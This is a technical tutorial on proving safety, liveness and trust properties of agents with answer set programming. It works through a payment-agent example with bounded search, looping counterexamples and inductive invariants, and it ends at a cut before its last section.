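# Proving safety and trust properties of agents with answer set programming

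## Agents as logic programs and answer sets as their possible runs

In answer set programming (ASP), a person describes a problem as a set of logical rules, and a general-purpose program called a solver searches for solutions. Each solution is a set of facts called an answer set. ASP grew out of research on reasoning with incomplete information, and since the late 1990s people have used it for planning, product configuration and decision support on the Space Shuttle. It can also prove things about agents, which are systems that choose and carry out actions towards a goal. An engineer writes down which actions the agent has, when each is possible and what each changes. The answer sets of that description are the agent's possible runs, meaning the sequences of events the description permits. To find out whether the agent can ever pay an unapproved invoice, the engineer adds such a payment as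 a requirement and starts the solver. Any answer set it finds shows, step by step, how the payment could happen. If there is no answer set, the description permits no run in which the agent pays an unapproved invoice.

A safety property holds if something bad, such as an unapproved payment, never happens in any run. A trust property concerns whose information or actions an agent relies on, and under what conditions. For example, an agent might act on a supplier's message only if the bank confirms it. A proof of either kind of property is about the specification, and it applies to the running software only as far as the software matches the specification.

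Dyoub, Costantini and De Gasperis recount in *Answer set programming and agents* that the earliest work on agents in ASP used action description languages, which are small formal languages for stating what actions do. Later projects built whole agents around a solver, in a loop of observing, thinking and acting. Dyoub and colleagues find ASP too rigid for the parts of an agent that must react, take initiative or communicate, and would keep it for reasoning and planning. Their objection is to building agents in ASP, and proving something about an agent only requires writing a specification alongside its existing software. Ji (2026) does this in *Reconfigurable Action Theories* for agent harnesses, the software around a language model that offers it tools, passes on its calls and enforces policies. The resulting models are for reasoning about a harness and do not replace its scheduler or tools.

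### Rules, choices and constraints

A rule has a head and a body, with the sign `:-` ("if") between them. Lifschitz (2008), in *What Is Answer Set Programming?*, introduces the main kinds of rule with a program of four lines:

```
p :- q.
q :- not r.
{s,t} :- p.
:- s, not t.
```

The first line makes p true if q is true. The `not` in the second line is default negation, so `not r` holds when the program gives no way to derive r. No rule has r as its head, so q follows, and then p. The third line is a choice rule. When p holds, an answer set may include s, t, both or neither, so the first three lines have four answer sets: {p, q}, {p, q, s}, {p, q, t} and {p, q, s, t}. Numbers around the braces limit how many atoms can be chosen, so `1 {s,t} 1` would mean exactly one of the two. The last line, which has no head, is a constraint. It eliminates every answer set in which its body holds, here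 {p, q, s}. The proofs described below depend on the fact that a constraint never creates an answer set.

Default negation is easy to misuse in a safety rule. Lifschitz repeats John McCarthy's example of a bus at a railway crossing. The rule `cross :- not train.` lets the bus cross whenever there is no information about an approaching train, even if nobody has checked. The rule `cross :- -train.` uses classical negation, written with a minus sign, and lets the bus cross only if the program can derive that no train is coming. An answer set may contain `train`, `-train`, or neither, and if it contains neither, only the first rule lets the bus cross. When a lack of evidence for `p` is enough to conclude that `p` is false, as with a complete list of employees, the programmer can add a rule that derives `-p` from `not p`.

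### Answer sets and the reduct

Default negation makes the meaning of a program seem circular, because what the program derives depends on what it fails to derive. *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming* (Gelfond and Lifschitz, 1988) introduced the accepted solution, calling answer sets "stable models". One guesses a set X of facts and then checks whether the rules reproduce it. The check uses a simplified program called the reduct. One forms it by deleting every rule whose body contains `not a` for some a in X, and then removing the remaining `not` parts from the other rules. The reduct has no default negation, so if it consists of ordinary rules with plain facts as heads, exactly one smallest set of facts satisfies it. If that set is X, then X is an answer set.

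Take a program of two rules:

```
p :- not q.
q :- not p.
```

There are four sets to try.

| Guess X | Reduct | Smallest set satisfying the reduct | Answer set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| { } | `p.` and `q.` | {p, q} | no |
| {p} | `p.` | {p} | yes |
| {q} | `q.` | {q} | yes |
| {p, q} | no rules left | { } | no |

The program `p :- not q. q :- not p.` has two answer sets, {p} and {q}. For the guess {p}, the second rule is deleted because it contains `not p`, and the first loses the condition `not q` and becomes the fact p, so the guess yields {p} again. The guess {q} works the same way. The single rule `p :- not p.` has no answer set, because the empty guess yields {p} and the guess {p} yields the empty set. Gelfond and Lifschitz wanted each program to have one definite meaning and regarded their semantics as inapplicable to both of these programs. ASP makes use of both cases by representing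 a problem with many solutions as a program with many answer sets, and a problem with no solution as a program with none.

The definition also excludes facts supported only by themselves. Ji notes that both the empty set and {p} satisfy the rule `p :- p.` in ordinary logic, but only the empty set is an answer set. The rule contains no `not`, so its reduct is the rule itself for every guess, and the smallest set that satisfies it is empty. The same holds for longer loops. If the only reason to trust service A is that B vouches for it, and the only reason to trust B is that A vouches for it, the program derives trust in neither. Ordinary propositional logic would also allow a model in which both are trusted.

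### Grounding and solving

ASP systems compute answer sets in two stages. The first, grounding, replaces variables with constants, so a rule about any payment X becomes one rule for each payment that the program mentions. The result can be huge. In *Grounding and Solving in Answer Set Programming*, Kaufmann, Leone and colleagues (2015) give the example of a rule with n variables that can each stand for either of two objects, which has 2ⁿ ground instances. Grounders such as gringo keep the number down by working upwards from the given facts. They check the conditions in a rule's body one by one, and generate an instance only if every positive condition matches a fact that some rule could derive. The head of each new instance then counts as derivable too. Some programs have no finite grounding. Given `p(0).` and `p(f(X)) :- p(X).`, a grounder would never finish. A clock that counts upwards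 without limit has the same effect, so specifications of agents usually fix a number of steps.

The solver then searches the ground program. Modern solvers such as clasp use methods from satisfiability testing, the search for truth values that make a propositional formula true. They assign values tentatively, work out the consequences and, on reaching a contradiction, record its cause so that the search avoids the same combination later. They must also check that every true fact is properly supported. In an example by Kaufmann and colleagues, five rules have twelve models when read as plain implications. Only three remain when each true fact must be the head of some applicable rule. In one of these, x and y are true only because of each other, so a test for such loops rejects it, leaving two answer sets. Solvers run the loop test during the search because the number of conditions needed to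 exclude every loop in advance can grow exponentially. The search can also take exponential time, but Lifschitz notes that in principle it always ends, unlike query evaluation in the older logic language Prolog. It can also continue past the first answer set and list them all. According to lecture slides from Simon Fraser University, the solution to a problem in Prolog is a derivation, whereas in ASP it is a model of the specification. The ASP approach is called model generation, and for an agent the model is a complete run that an engineer can read.

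### States, actions and inertia

Descriptions of agents need fluents, which are facts that can change, such as whether someone has approved a payment. A state assigns true or false to every fluent, and an action leads from one state to the next. In Ji's definitions, exactly one action occurs at each step, and a law of the form "nonexecutable a if φ" blocks the action a in every state where the condition φ holds. A state s′ can follow a state s through a if no law blocks a in s and if every value in s′ is caused by an effect of the action, a law that relates facts within one state, or inertia.

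Inertia is the presumption that things stay as they are. Without it, a specification would have to list, for each action, everything that the action leaves alone, a nuisance that researchers know as the frame problem. In ASP one rule per fluent takes care of it, in the version that Lifschitz gives:

```
p(T+1) :- p(T), not -p(T+1), time(T).
```

If p is true at time T and nothing shows that it becomes false at T+1, it remains true. The rule uses classical negation to express that p is false at T+1, and default negation to express that nothing shows this.

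Ji distinguishes basic fluents, which persist by inertia, from defined fluents, whose values the laws must determine anew in each state. In one of Ji's examples, a harness loads a calculator for its agent to use. Whether the calculator is registered is a basic fluent. Whether it is ready for use is a defined fluent, true exactly while the calculator is registered and the task is unfinished. If readiness were subject to inertia, it could remain true after those conditions ended, and an agent might keep using a tool after its permission had lapsed.

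### A payment agent

An example agent handles a single payment. It has three fluents, `approved`, `queued` and `paid`, which are all false at the start, and it performs one of four actions at each step.

| Action | Possible when | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| approve | always | approved becomes true |
| queue | approved is true | queued becomes true |
| revoke | approved is true | approved becomes false |
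| pay | queued is true | paid becomes true, queued becomes false |

As an ASP program for runs of three steps, the specification looks like this. Text after a percent sign is commentary.

```
#const n = 3.
step(0..n-1).
fluent(approved). fluent(queued). fluent(paid).
action(approve). action(queue). action(revoke). action(pay).

-holds(F,0) :- fluent(F).                      % start

1 { occurs(A,T) : action(A) } 1 :- step(T).    % one action per step

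:- occurs(queue,T),  not holds(approved,T).    % preconditions
:- occurs(revoke,T), not holds(approved,T).
:- occurs(pay,T),    not holds(queued,T).

holds(approved,T+1)  :- occurs(approve,T).     % effects
holds(queued,T+1)    :- occurs(queue,T).
-holds(approved,T+1) :- occurs(revoke,T).
holds(paid,T+1)      :- occurs(pay,T).
-holds(queued,T+1)   :- occurs(pay,T).

holds(F,T+1)  :- holds(F,T),  not -holds(F,T+1), step(T).   % inertia
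-holds(F,T+1) :- -holds(F,T), not holds(F,T+1),  step(T).
```

The choice rule generates all 64 sequences of three actions, and the three precondition constraints discard those that contain an impossible step. Once the actions are fixed, the initial state, the effect rules and the two inertia rules determine every fluent at each moment, so the permitted sequences and the answer sets correspond one to one. One can see this by inspection in a program this small, but larger formalisms need a theorem, such as the one Ji proves for the translation from finite reconfigurable systems to ASP, up to a fixed run length.

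The runs are few enough to count by hand. The first action must be "approve", since the initial state blocks the other three. The second can be "approve", "queue" or "revoke". If it is "approve", the state does not change, so the same three actions are possible in the last step. If it is "queue", all four actions are possible, and if it is "revoke", only "approve" is possible. That makes 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 runs, and a solver told to list all answer sets returns eight.

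### Safety and liveness

The property wanted of this agent is that "pay" never occurs while `approved` is false. It is a safety property in the exact sense that Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave to the term. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states (one that stops repeats its last state for ever) and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if all its executions belong to the set. Write $S^*$ for the finite sequences of states, $S^\omega$ for the infinite ones and $\sigma_i$ for the first i states of σ. P is then a safety property if

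$$\forall \sigma \in S^\omega:\ \sigma \notin P \Rightarrow \exists i\ \forall \beta \in S^\omega:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P.$$

In words, every execution that violates P reaches a point after which no continuation β can make it satisfy P. A payment without approval is such a violation, provided that each state also records the action that led to it. Nothing that happens after the payment can make the run satisfy the property.

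A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that the agent eventually makes every payment it has queued. Here no finite beginning is ever beyond repair:

$$\forall \alpha \in S^*\ \exists \beta \in S^\omega:\ \alpha\beta \in P.$$

The payment agent lacks this property, because after queueing the payment it may repeat "approve" forever. No finite part of that run demonstrates the failure, since the payment could always come at the next step. Tripakis (2019) explains in *Formal Specification* that error traces are finite for safety properties and infinite for liveness properties. A search through runs of limited length is therefore better suited to finding safety violations than failures of liveness. According to the newsletter Computer Things, a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, so an engineer who cares about payments arriving has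 to state that requirement separately. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

### Proof by refutation

To prove the safety property, one tries to refute it. Two more lines define the violation and then require it:

```
violation :- occurs(pay,T), not holds(approved,T).
:- not violation.
```

Because the specification gives `approved` a definite value at every moment, `not holds(approved,T)` here means that approval really is absent, and the problem with the railway crossing does not arise. The first line adds a new fact, `violation`, to the answer sets in which an unapproved payment occurs, and changes nothing else. The second line removes every answer set that lacks this fact. The remaining answer sets are exactly the runs that violate the property. If the solver returns one, its `occurs` facts, in time order, are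 a counterexample. If the enlarged program has no answer set, no run of the specification contains an unapproved payment, and the property is proved for the runs the program covers.

Lifschitz applies the same reasoning to graphs. One of his programs describes the sets of at least ten vertices in a given graph in which every two vertices are joined by an edge. If the solver finds no answer set, the graph contains no such set. This conclusion follows only if the solver searches exhaustively. Testing a thousand runs without finding a fault does not rule out a fault in the others.

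The program has to require the violation, not the desired property. If the second line were `:- violation.`, the solver would look for a run without a violation. Finding one would show only that the agent can avoid the violation, even if it commits it in every other run.

With three steps, the enlarged payment program has no answer set. Only one of the eight runs, "approve, queue, pay", includes a payment, and approval still holds when the payment occurs. The result covers only runs of three steps. It is informative only because the specification itself has runs, since a program with contradictory rules would have no answer sets either, whatever property one added to it.

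## Searching for violations up to a fixed number of steps

The payment program follows a general scheme that researchers developed for planning. A planner looks for actions that lead from a starting state to a goal. Someone checking a safety property looks for actions that lead to a violation, and can use the same program with the violation as the goal. Son, Pontelli and colleagues (2022), in *Answer Set Planning*, survey this work and give a standard encoding. In the notation of the payment program it looks like this:

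```
time(0..n).  step(0..n-1).

holds(f,0).                                     % f is true at the start
possible(a,T) :- time(T), holds(g,T).           % a is possible if g is true
holds(f,T+1)  :- occurs(a,T), holds(g,T).       % a makes f true if g is true
holds(f,T)    :- time(T), holds(g,T).           % f is true whenever g is true

1 { occurs(A,T) : action(A) } 1 :- step(T).     % one action per step
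:- occurs(A,T), not possible(A,T).              % no impossible actions

holds(F,T+1)  :- step(T), holds(F,T),  not -holds(F,T+1).    % inertia
-holds(F,T+1) :- step(T), -holds(F,T), not holds(F,T+1).

violation :- ...                                % what must never happen
:- not violation.
```

The letters f, g and a stand for particular fluents and actions. For each law of the specification, an engineer writes a line like one of the first four rules, with a minus sign before `holds` where a fluent is false. The choice rule, the constraint on impossible actions and the inertia rules are the same for every agent. The fourth rule covers indirect effects. In an example by Son and colleagues, a suitcase has two latches and is locked whenever either is down. The engineer leaves the lock out of the rule for opening a latch, because whether the suitcase is locked follows from the positions of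 the latches.

The payment program lists the conditions that forbid an action, whereas the encoding above lists the conditions that permit one. If an engineer forgets a precondition in the payment program, the action is always possible, and the solver may report a violation that the real agent could never commit. In the encoding above, the solver may instead miss a real violation, because an action never occurs if the engineer omits its `possible` rule.

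The choice rule requires an action at every step, so the program describes runs of exactly n steps, with a violation possible at any step. If an agent can get stuck, a short run that ends in a violation may be impossible to extend to n steps, and the program would miss it. The payment agent cannot get stuck, because "approve" is always possible. For an agent that can, one remedy is to solve the program for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, which also makes the first counterexample as short as possible. Another is to drop the lower limit from the choice rule, so that the agent may do nothing at a step. *Domain-Dependent Knowledge in Answer Set Planning* and *Planning with Preferences using Logic Programming* state that their encoding is correct for runs up to a maximum length n: every answer set contains a run of k steps that reaches the goal, for some k between 0 and n.

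### Why the answer sets are the violating runs

The method depends on a correspondence between answer sets and runs. Son and colleagues state it for specifications in which every possible action has at least one resulting state. A sequence $s_0a_0s_1\dots a_{n-1}s_n$ is then a run that reaches the goal if and only if the program has an answer set M such that

$$occurs(a_i,i)\in M \ \text{ for } 0\le i<n, \qquad s_i=\{f \mid holds(f,i)\in M\} \ \text{ for } 0\le i\le n.$$

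We can check that an answer set describes a run by following it forward in time. The choice rule and the constraint supply one possible action per step, so only the fluents need checking. Suppose `approved` is true at time 2 and the agent performs "queue". Only two rules could make `approved` false at time 3: the effect rule for "revoke", which does not apply, and the inertia rule for false fluents, which requires `approved` to be false at time 2. So no rule derives `-holds(approved,3)`, and the other inertia rule derives `holds(approved,3)`. If the agent performs "revoke" instead, the effect rule makes `approved` false, which blocks the inertia rule that would have kept it true. In both cases the next state matches the specification.

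In the other direction, one takes a run, collects its facts and forms the reduct. An inertia rule stays in the reduct only if its conclusion agrees with the run. The rules in the reduct derive the facts for time 0, then time 1, and so on to time n, and nothing else. The collected facts are therefore an answer set.

Adding the rules for a violation preserves the one-to-one correspondence between answer sets and runs, because rules that define new atoms without circularity through `not` extend each answer set in exactly one way. *Bounded LTL Model Checking with Stable Models* (Heljanko and Niemelä, 2003) uses this general fact. The constraint then removes the runs without a violation, leaving exactly one answer set for each violating run of n steps.

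If an action can have several outcomes, as when a bank may accept or reject a transfer, each outcome has its own answer set. In planning, an "optimistic plan" is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal under at least one outcome. This is the right notion for a safety check, because one bad outcome is enough to violate the property. The check also requires every possible action to have a resulting state. If an action made the same fluent both true and false, runs containing it would have no answer set, and the search would miss any violation that followed. None of the payment agent's actions does this.

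### The fault in the payment agent

The search finds no violation in three steps. With four steps, the specification has 24 runs, and in one of them the agent pays without approval.

| Time | approved | queued | paid | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | false | false | approve |
| 1 | true | false | false | queue |
| 2 | true | true | false | revoke |
| 3 | false | true | false | pay |
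| 4 | false | false | true | |

The agent checks for approval when it queues the payment and does not check again. "Revoke" withdraws the approval but does not change the queue, so the payment stays queued by inertia, and "pay" requires only a queued payment. No shorter run can violate the property, because the payment must be approved before it is queued, and the approval must then be withdrawn before the payment is made. With five steps there are four violating runs, all variations on this one. Three have an additional action before "revoke", and in the fourth the agent approves the payment after making it.

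One more effect rule repairs the specification:

```
-holds(queued,T+1) :- occurs(revoke,T).
```

In the repaired agent, revoking approval also removes the payment from the queue. Its 23 four-step runs are the original 24 without the one that violated the property, so the solver finds no answer set. An engineer could instead make approval a precondition of "pay". That would also prevent unapproved payments, but the revoked payment would stay in the queue, and the agent could send it as soon as someone approved it again. Both designs satisfy the safety property, so the engineer has to decide which one the company wants.

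### What a negative result proves

If the program for bound n has no answer set, then no run of n steps that starts in an initial state of the specification contains a violation. If the agent can always continue, or the program allows it to do nothing, the result also covers every shorter run. For example, the repaired payment agent has 13,058 runs of ten steps, and a single check that finds no answer set rules out a violation in all of them.

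Finding no violation within n steps does not rule out one at step n + 1. The original payment agent passes the check at three steps and fails it at four. For this reason, Heljanko and Niemelä consider bounded checking best suited to "bug hunting" and usually inconclusive when it finds nothing. A large enough bound would make the check conclusive, but they note that an exact one is often infeasible to compute, and the bounds that are easy to obtain grow exponentially with the size of the system. Giordano, Martelli and Theseider Dupré (2015), in *Achieving completeness in the verification of action theories by Bounded Model Checking in ASP*, point out that a procedure that keeps trying larger bounds never stops if the property is true. Proving a property for runs of every length requires an additional argument, such as an inductive invariant.

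### Counterexamples that loop

A liveness property fails only in an infinite run, which a solver can represent as a finite path if the run eventually repeats the same steps forever. If the state at time n is the same as the state at an earlier time L, the agent can repeat its steps between L and n forever, because the possible next steps depend only on the present state. In a system with finitely many states, if a property in the usual temporal logics fails in some infinite run, it also fails in one that loops this way.

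Take the property that a queued payment eventually leaves the queue. In the notation of linear temporal logic (LTL) it is $\Box(queued \rightarrow \Diamond\neg queued)$, where □ means "at every moment from now on" and ◇ means "now or at some later moment". A run violates it if a payment enters the queue and stays there for ever. In a looping run this means that `queued` is true throughout the loop. The following lines replace the two `violation` lines:

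```
1 { loop(L) : step(L) } 1.                   % state n repeats state L
:- loop(L), holds(F,L),  not holds(F,n).
:- loop(L), -holds(F,L), holds(F,n).

inloop(T) :- loop(L), step(T), T >= L.
:- inloop(T), not holds(queued,T).           % the payment never leaves
```

With three steps, the repaired agent has two such runs. One is "approve, queue, approve", which has equal states at times 2 and 3. This is the start of the endless approving described earlier. In the other, the agent repeats "queue" in the same way.

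An engineer may object that no real agent behaves like this. A fairness assumption makes the objection precise. It could require that if "pay" remains possible from some moment on, the agent eventually performs it. In a looping run, either "pay" is impossible somewhere in the loop or it occurs there:

```
fair :- inloop(T), not holds(queued,T).
fair :- inloop(T), occurs(pay,T).
:- not fair.
```

The fairness condition rules out both counterexamples and any longer ones. In a counterexample, `queued` must stay true throughout the loop, so under fairness "pay" must occur there. But "pay" makes `queued` false, so the run is not a counterexample.

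The assumption has to suit the design. Consider the alternative repair, in which "pay" requires approval and "revoke" leaves the queue alone. After "approve, queue" the agent could alternate between "revoke" and "approve" for ever. "Pay" would be possible at every second moment but never continuously, so the assumption would not exclude this run. One would need a stronger assumption, that an action which is possible infinitely often also occurs infinitely often. Heljanko and Niemelä give an example of a property with its fairness assumption built in:

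$$(\Box\Diamond sch_1 \wedge \Box\Diamond sch_2) \rightarrow \Box(tr_1 \rightarrow \Diamond cs_1).$$

The proof assumes that the scheduler gives each of the two processes a turn infinitely often. Under this assumption, whenever process 1 tries to enter its critical section, it eventually does.

Sometimes the engineer can build fairness into the agent. Giordano and colleagues describe an agent that repeatedly checks the mailboxes of two employees, a and b, and delivers mail to one of them. When they check the property "mail for a is eventually delivered", they find a loop in which new mail for b keeps arriving and the agent always serves b. They then add a priority rule: after delivering mail to one employee, the agent must serve the other before serving the first again, if the other has mail waiting. With this rule, the property holds without assuming that the agent is fair.

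### Heljanko and Niemelä's encoding and tests

Heljanko and Niemelä extended this kind of search to all of LTL except the "next moment" operator. They describe systems as Petri nets, diagrams in which places hold tokens and transitions move them. A transition can occur when all its input places hold a token. It removes those tokens and puts one in each output place. No place in their nets ever holds more than one token, so a place behaves like a fluent and a transition like an action.

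Their logic program resembles the planning encoding, with choice rules for transitions and an inertia rule for each place, but it allows several transitions in one step if they do not compete for a token. It also allows idle steps, but only at the beginning, so that a short run does not reappear with its idle steps in different positions. Further rules guess which earlier state, if any, equals the last one, and check the guess.

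To check a property, they negate it and give every part of the resulting formula its own atom at every moment. The formula "$f_1$ until $f_2$" requires $f_2$ to become true at some moment and $f_1$ to be true until then. Its translation has three rules:

```
f(i)   :- f2(i).
f(i)   :- f1(i), f(i+1).
f(n+1) :- nl(i), f(i).
```

Here `nl(i)` marks the state to which the run returns after its last state. The rules benefit from the fact that answer sets exclude circular support. Suppose $f_1$ is always true and $f_2$ is never true in the loop. Then f at each state could be supported by f at the next, all the way round the loop. Ordinary propositional logic would allow this, so f could count as true even though $f_2$ never becomes true. An answer set leaves f out, just as it leaves out the trust between two services that only vouch for each other. Encodings in propositional logic need extra conditions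 to rule out such circular support. Heljanko and Niemelä's program grows only linearly with the net, the formula and the bound, whereas the earlier translation into propositional logic grew faster than linearly with the formula.

They prove that every answer set yields a real counterexample, and that the program finds one whenever a looping or deadlocked run of at most n steps violates the property. The program can also report a run that neither loops nor ends, if every continuation violates the property, which lets it find violations of safety properties at smaller values of n.

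The tests used the solver Smodels on a 1 GHz computer and compared it with NuSMV, an established model checker. NuSMV has a bounded engine based on a satisfiability solver and another engine that computes all reachable states in a compressed form called a binary decision diagram (BDD). The test systems came from a collection of deadlock problems, and every system in the table contains a deadlock.

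| System | Reachable states | Smodels | NuSMV, bounded | NuSMV, BDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP(12) | 531,440 | found at 1 step, 0.0 s | none up to 8 steps, 984.4 s | 0.2 s |
| Q(1) | 123,596 | found at 9 steps, 0.0 s | none up to 11 steps, 2,669.8 s | 2.9 s |
| MMGT(4) | 66,308 | found at 8 steps, 174.9 s | found at 12 steps, 84.9 s | 0.4 s |
| DARTES(1) | over 1,500,000 | found at 32 steps, 0.4 s | out of memory | out of memory |
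| KEY(2) | 536 | none up to 29 steps, 2,089.7 s | none up to 30 steps, 2,531.9 s | 0.1 s |

DP(12) is the dining philosophers problem, in which twelve diners share twelve forks and each needs two to eat. Smodels finds the deadlock with a bound of one step because the encoding lets all the diners act at once. When Heljanko and Niemelä allowed only one transition per step, Smodels took 707.3 seconds to establish that nine steps were not enough to reach the deadlock.

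A bounded search can find no violation even when the system has one. On KEY(2), Smodels took about 35 minutes to prove that there is no deadlock within 29 steps. The system does have a deadlock, which the BDD engine found in a tenth of a second by going through all 536 states. On DARTES(1), which has more than 1.5 million states, Smodels needed less than half a second. The number of states is therefore a poor guide to how long a bounded search will take.

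Heljanko and Niemelä tested full temporal logic on deadlock-free versions of the dining philosophers problem, using formulas with many nested "until" operators. With eight philosophers, Smodels took 1.5 seconds and NuSMV's bounded engine took 64.0. With ten, the times were 25.9 and 1,257.1 seconds, and NuSMV took almost 1,100 seconds just to write out the problem for its solver. With twelve, Smodels found a counterexample in 889.4 seconds, and neither NuSMV engine finished within half an hour. The comparison favours Heljanko and Niemelä's encoding, because they designed the formulas to bring out its advantage over the earlier translation. The machine and the solvers are more than twenty years old, so the absolute times are a poor guide to the speed of current tools.

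Much of the work in such a search goes into checking bounds at which no matching run exists. Giordano and colleagues observed this in a version of their mail problem with fifteen mailboxes, where the solver had to find a run with deliveries in a given order. A method like Heljanko and Niemelä's ran for more than an hour without an answer, mainly because it was slow to establish that no shorter run met the requirement. Giordano and colleagues' own method, which uses an automaton to track progress through the formula, took 28 seconds.

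### Temporal answer set programming

Engineers no longer have to write time stamps and translate formulas by hand. The tool telingo, which *Computational methods for Dynamic Answer Set Programming* (2025) calls the first temporal ASP solver, adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "previously" to the language of the ASP system clingo. Its logic comes from *Temporal Answer Set Programming on Finite Traces* (Cabalar, Kaminski and colleagues, 2018). Earlier temporal versions of ASP used infinite runs, which ordinary ASP solvers cannot compute. Cabalar and colleagues restrict the logic to finite runs and prove that any of its formulas can be translated into a form close to ordinary logic programs. Telingo lengthens the run step by step and keeps what it has already computed. Operators about the past suit this procedure because their values are known by the time the solver needs them.

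Finite runs are enough for safety properties, but they change the meaning of liveness. In telingo's logic, "eventually" means "before the run ends". The two-step run "approve, queue" therefore violates the property that a queued payment eventually leaves the queue, but only because the run stops too soon. To find a real failure, the engineer still has to require a loop. *Temporal Answer Set Programming* (2020) lists using automata to verify systems written for telingo as future research. It also notes that telingo does not use temporal information during grounding.

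*Implementing Metric Temporal Answer Set Programming* (Becker, Cabalar and colleagues, 2026) adds clock time by attaching intervals to the operators, so that $\Diamond_{[0..48)}\neg queued$ means that the payment leaves the queue in less than 48 time units. Such a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property, because a finite run can show that the deadline was missed. In one test problem, a man has an hour to get from his office to the dentist and must fetch cash and an insurance card on the way. Going to the cash machine first and then home for the card takes 55 minutes, while the opposite order takes 70. Both routes have three steps, so a specification that counted only steps could not distinguish them.

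Plain ASP handles such times badly because grounding produces rules for every possible clock reading. Becker and colleagues also translate their programs into ASP with difference constraints, which are conditions of the form x − y ≤ d that a specialised part of the solver checks without listing the possible times. *Compiling Metric Temporal Answer Set Programming* (2025) reports a first comparison. At the finest of three time resolutions, plain clingo produced about 30 million rules and took 143 seconds to ground and 609 to solve. With difference constraints, there were 2,165 rules at every resolution, and solving took no measurable time. The paper calls these results indicative and warns that in the worst case the constraints can need as much space as the plain translation. *Reducing Arbitrary Metric Temporal Formulas into Logic Programs under Answer Set Semantics* (2026) continues this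 work with a reduction for metric formulas of any form. Telingo still lacks clock time, and Becker and colleagues offer their translations as a blueprint for adding it.

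## Proofs that hold for runs of any length

The repaired payment agent commits no violation in ten steps, but a ten-step check doesn't cover longer runs. Induction covers runs of any length by checking only the initial state and a single step of the agent. A solver can also check longer and longer runs until any longer run would have to revisit a state, which means there is no new behavior left to check.

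### Induction with two solver calls

An inductive invariant is a condition on states that holds at the start and that every possible step preserves. In the notation of *Software Verification with PDR* (2019), I(s) means that s is an initial state, and T(s,s′) means that the system can go from s to s′ in one step. A condition C is an inductive invariant if

$$I(s)\Rightarrow C(s) \qquad\text{and}\qquad C(s)\wedge T(s,s')\Rightarrow C(s').$$

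A solver tests each formula by looking for a counterexample. For the initial-state check, it looks for an initial state in which C is false. For the step check, it looks for a single step from a state where C is true to one where C is false. That step may start from any combination of fluent values that satisfies C, even if the agent can never reach it.

If neither check finds an answer set, C is true in every state of every run, however long the run is. To prove this, suppose that some run reaches a state where C is false, and take the first such state. It cannot be an initial state, because the initial-state check would have found it. So another state comes just before it, and C is true there. But the step check would have found the step between these two states, because its program generates every state that satisfies C and every action possible in that state. Hence no such run exists.

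For the payment agent, the property is about an action, while an invariant is about states. A new fluent, `violated`, records whether an unapproved payment has ever occurred:

```
fluent(violated).
holds(violated,T+1) :- occurs(pay,T), not holds(approved,T).
```

No action makes `violated` false again, so by inertia it stays true once it becomes true. The condition to prove is "not violated". It passes the initial-state check, because every fluent is false at the start. For the step check, the engineer sets n to 1 and replaces the rule for the initial state with these lines:

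```
1 { holds(F,0); -holds(F,0) } 1 :- fluent(F).   % any state

:- holds(violated,0).            % the condition is true now
broken :- holds(violated,1).     % and false after one step
:- not broken.
```

The solver returns two answer sets. In both, `queued` is true, `approved` is false and the agent performs "pay". They differ only in whether `paid` was already true. Neither can occur in a real run, because revoking approval empties the queue in the repaired agent, so a payment is never queued without approval. The step check misses this because it covers only one step and assumes nothing about the past except "not violated". Its counterexamples are therefore spurious. They show that the induction fails, but the property may still hold.

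### Strengthening the condition

The remedy is to prove a stronger condition, here "not violated, and if queued then approved". It is true at the start, when the queue is empty. The step check needs two more lines:

```
:- holds(queued,0), not holds(approved,0).
broken :- holds(queued,1), not holds(approved,1).
```

Now there is no answer set. "Approve" and "queue" both leave `approved` true, and "revoke" empties the queue. "Pay" requires a queued payment, and the condition guarantees that a queued payment is approved. The property therefore holds for runs of any length. A stronger condition gives the solver more to prove, but it also lets the solver assume more about the state before the step, and this proof needs that extra assumption.

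Six states satisfy the strengthened condition, and between them they allow 16 different steps. Checking those 16 steps is enough for all runs.

The unrepaired agent fails the same test at "revoke", which leaves the payment in the queue. The agent can reach the state before this step by "approve, queue", so the strengthened condition is false for this agent. When a step check fails, the engineer should find out whether the starting state is reachable, for example with a bounded search, before deciding whether the fault is in the agent or the condition.

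Which condition works depends on the design. The alternative repair makes "pay" itself require approval. With that repair, "not violated" is already inductive, and "if queued then approved" is false.

K-induction, which *Software Verification with PDR* also covers, can help too. The solver assumes the property holds in k consecutive states and checks that it holds in the next one. The initial-state check must then cover the first k states of every run. With k = 2, the repaired agent needs no strengthening, because the spurious counterexamples start in a state with `queued` true and `approved` false, and no step leads into such a state.

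A program can also impose an invariant without proving it. *Human Emotion Verification by Action Languages via Answer Set Programming* (Brännström and Nieves, 2026) defines a rule that forbids an agent from taking actions that cause unwanted changes in a person's emotions. ASP constraints remove the runs that break the rule, so all the remaining runs satisfy the invariant. This is useful for choosing what an agent should do, but it proves nothing about an agent that chooses its actions in some other way.

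### Finding a stronger condition automatically

Inventing the right condition takes insight, which several methods try to make unnecessary. *k-Step Relative Inductive Generalization* (2010), a paper on model checking, works through an example in which an algorithm excludes one problematic state at a time, using a condition as general as it can justify. In the payment agent, one spurious counterexample starts with `approved` false, `queued` true and `paid` false. The condition "approved, or not queued, or paid" excludes exactly this combination. Dropping "or paid" leaves "approved or not queued", which is equivalent to "if queued then approved" and also excludes the other spurious state. Neither remaining part can be dropped, because "approved" alone is false when the agent starts, and the action "queue" makes "not queued" false.

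ASP solvers produce candidate invariants as they run, because they record the cause of every contradiction they meet as a learned constraint. *Discovering and Proving Invariants in Answer Set Programming and Planning* (Lühne, 2019) describes ginkgo, a system that restates these constraints for arbitrary times, uses ASP proofs to test whether they are invariants, and adds those that pass to the program. The test is necessary because a constraint learned from a particular starting state or goal may not hold elsewhere. *On the generalization of learned constraints for ASP solving in temporal domains* (2024) identifies a property of encodings under which learned constraints carry over to all time steps, and reports that most ASP planning encodings have this property or need only small changes to get it.

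*Automatic Verification of FSA Strategies via Counterexample-Guided Local Search for Invariants* studies strategies for classes of possibly infinitely many games. Verifying such strategies is undecidable, so no method can always succeed. The paper's method uses failed proofs to search for better invariants, and it verified most of the strategies in the experiments.

### Induction on the rules of games

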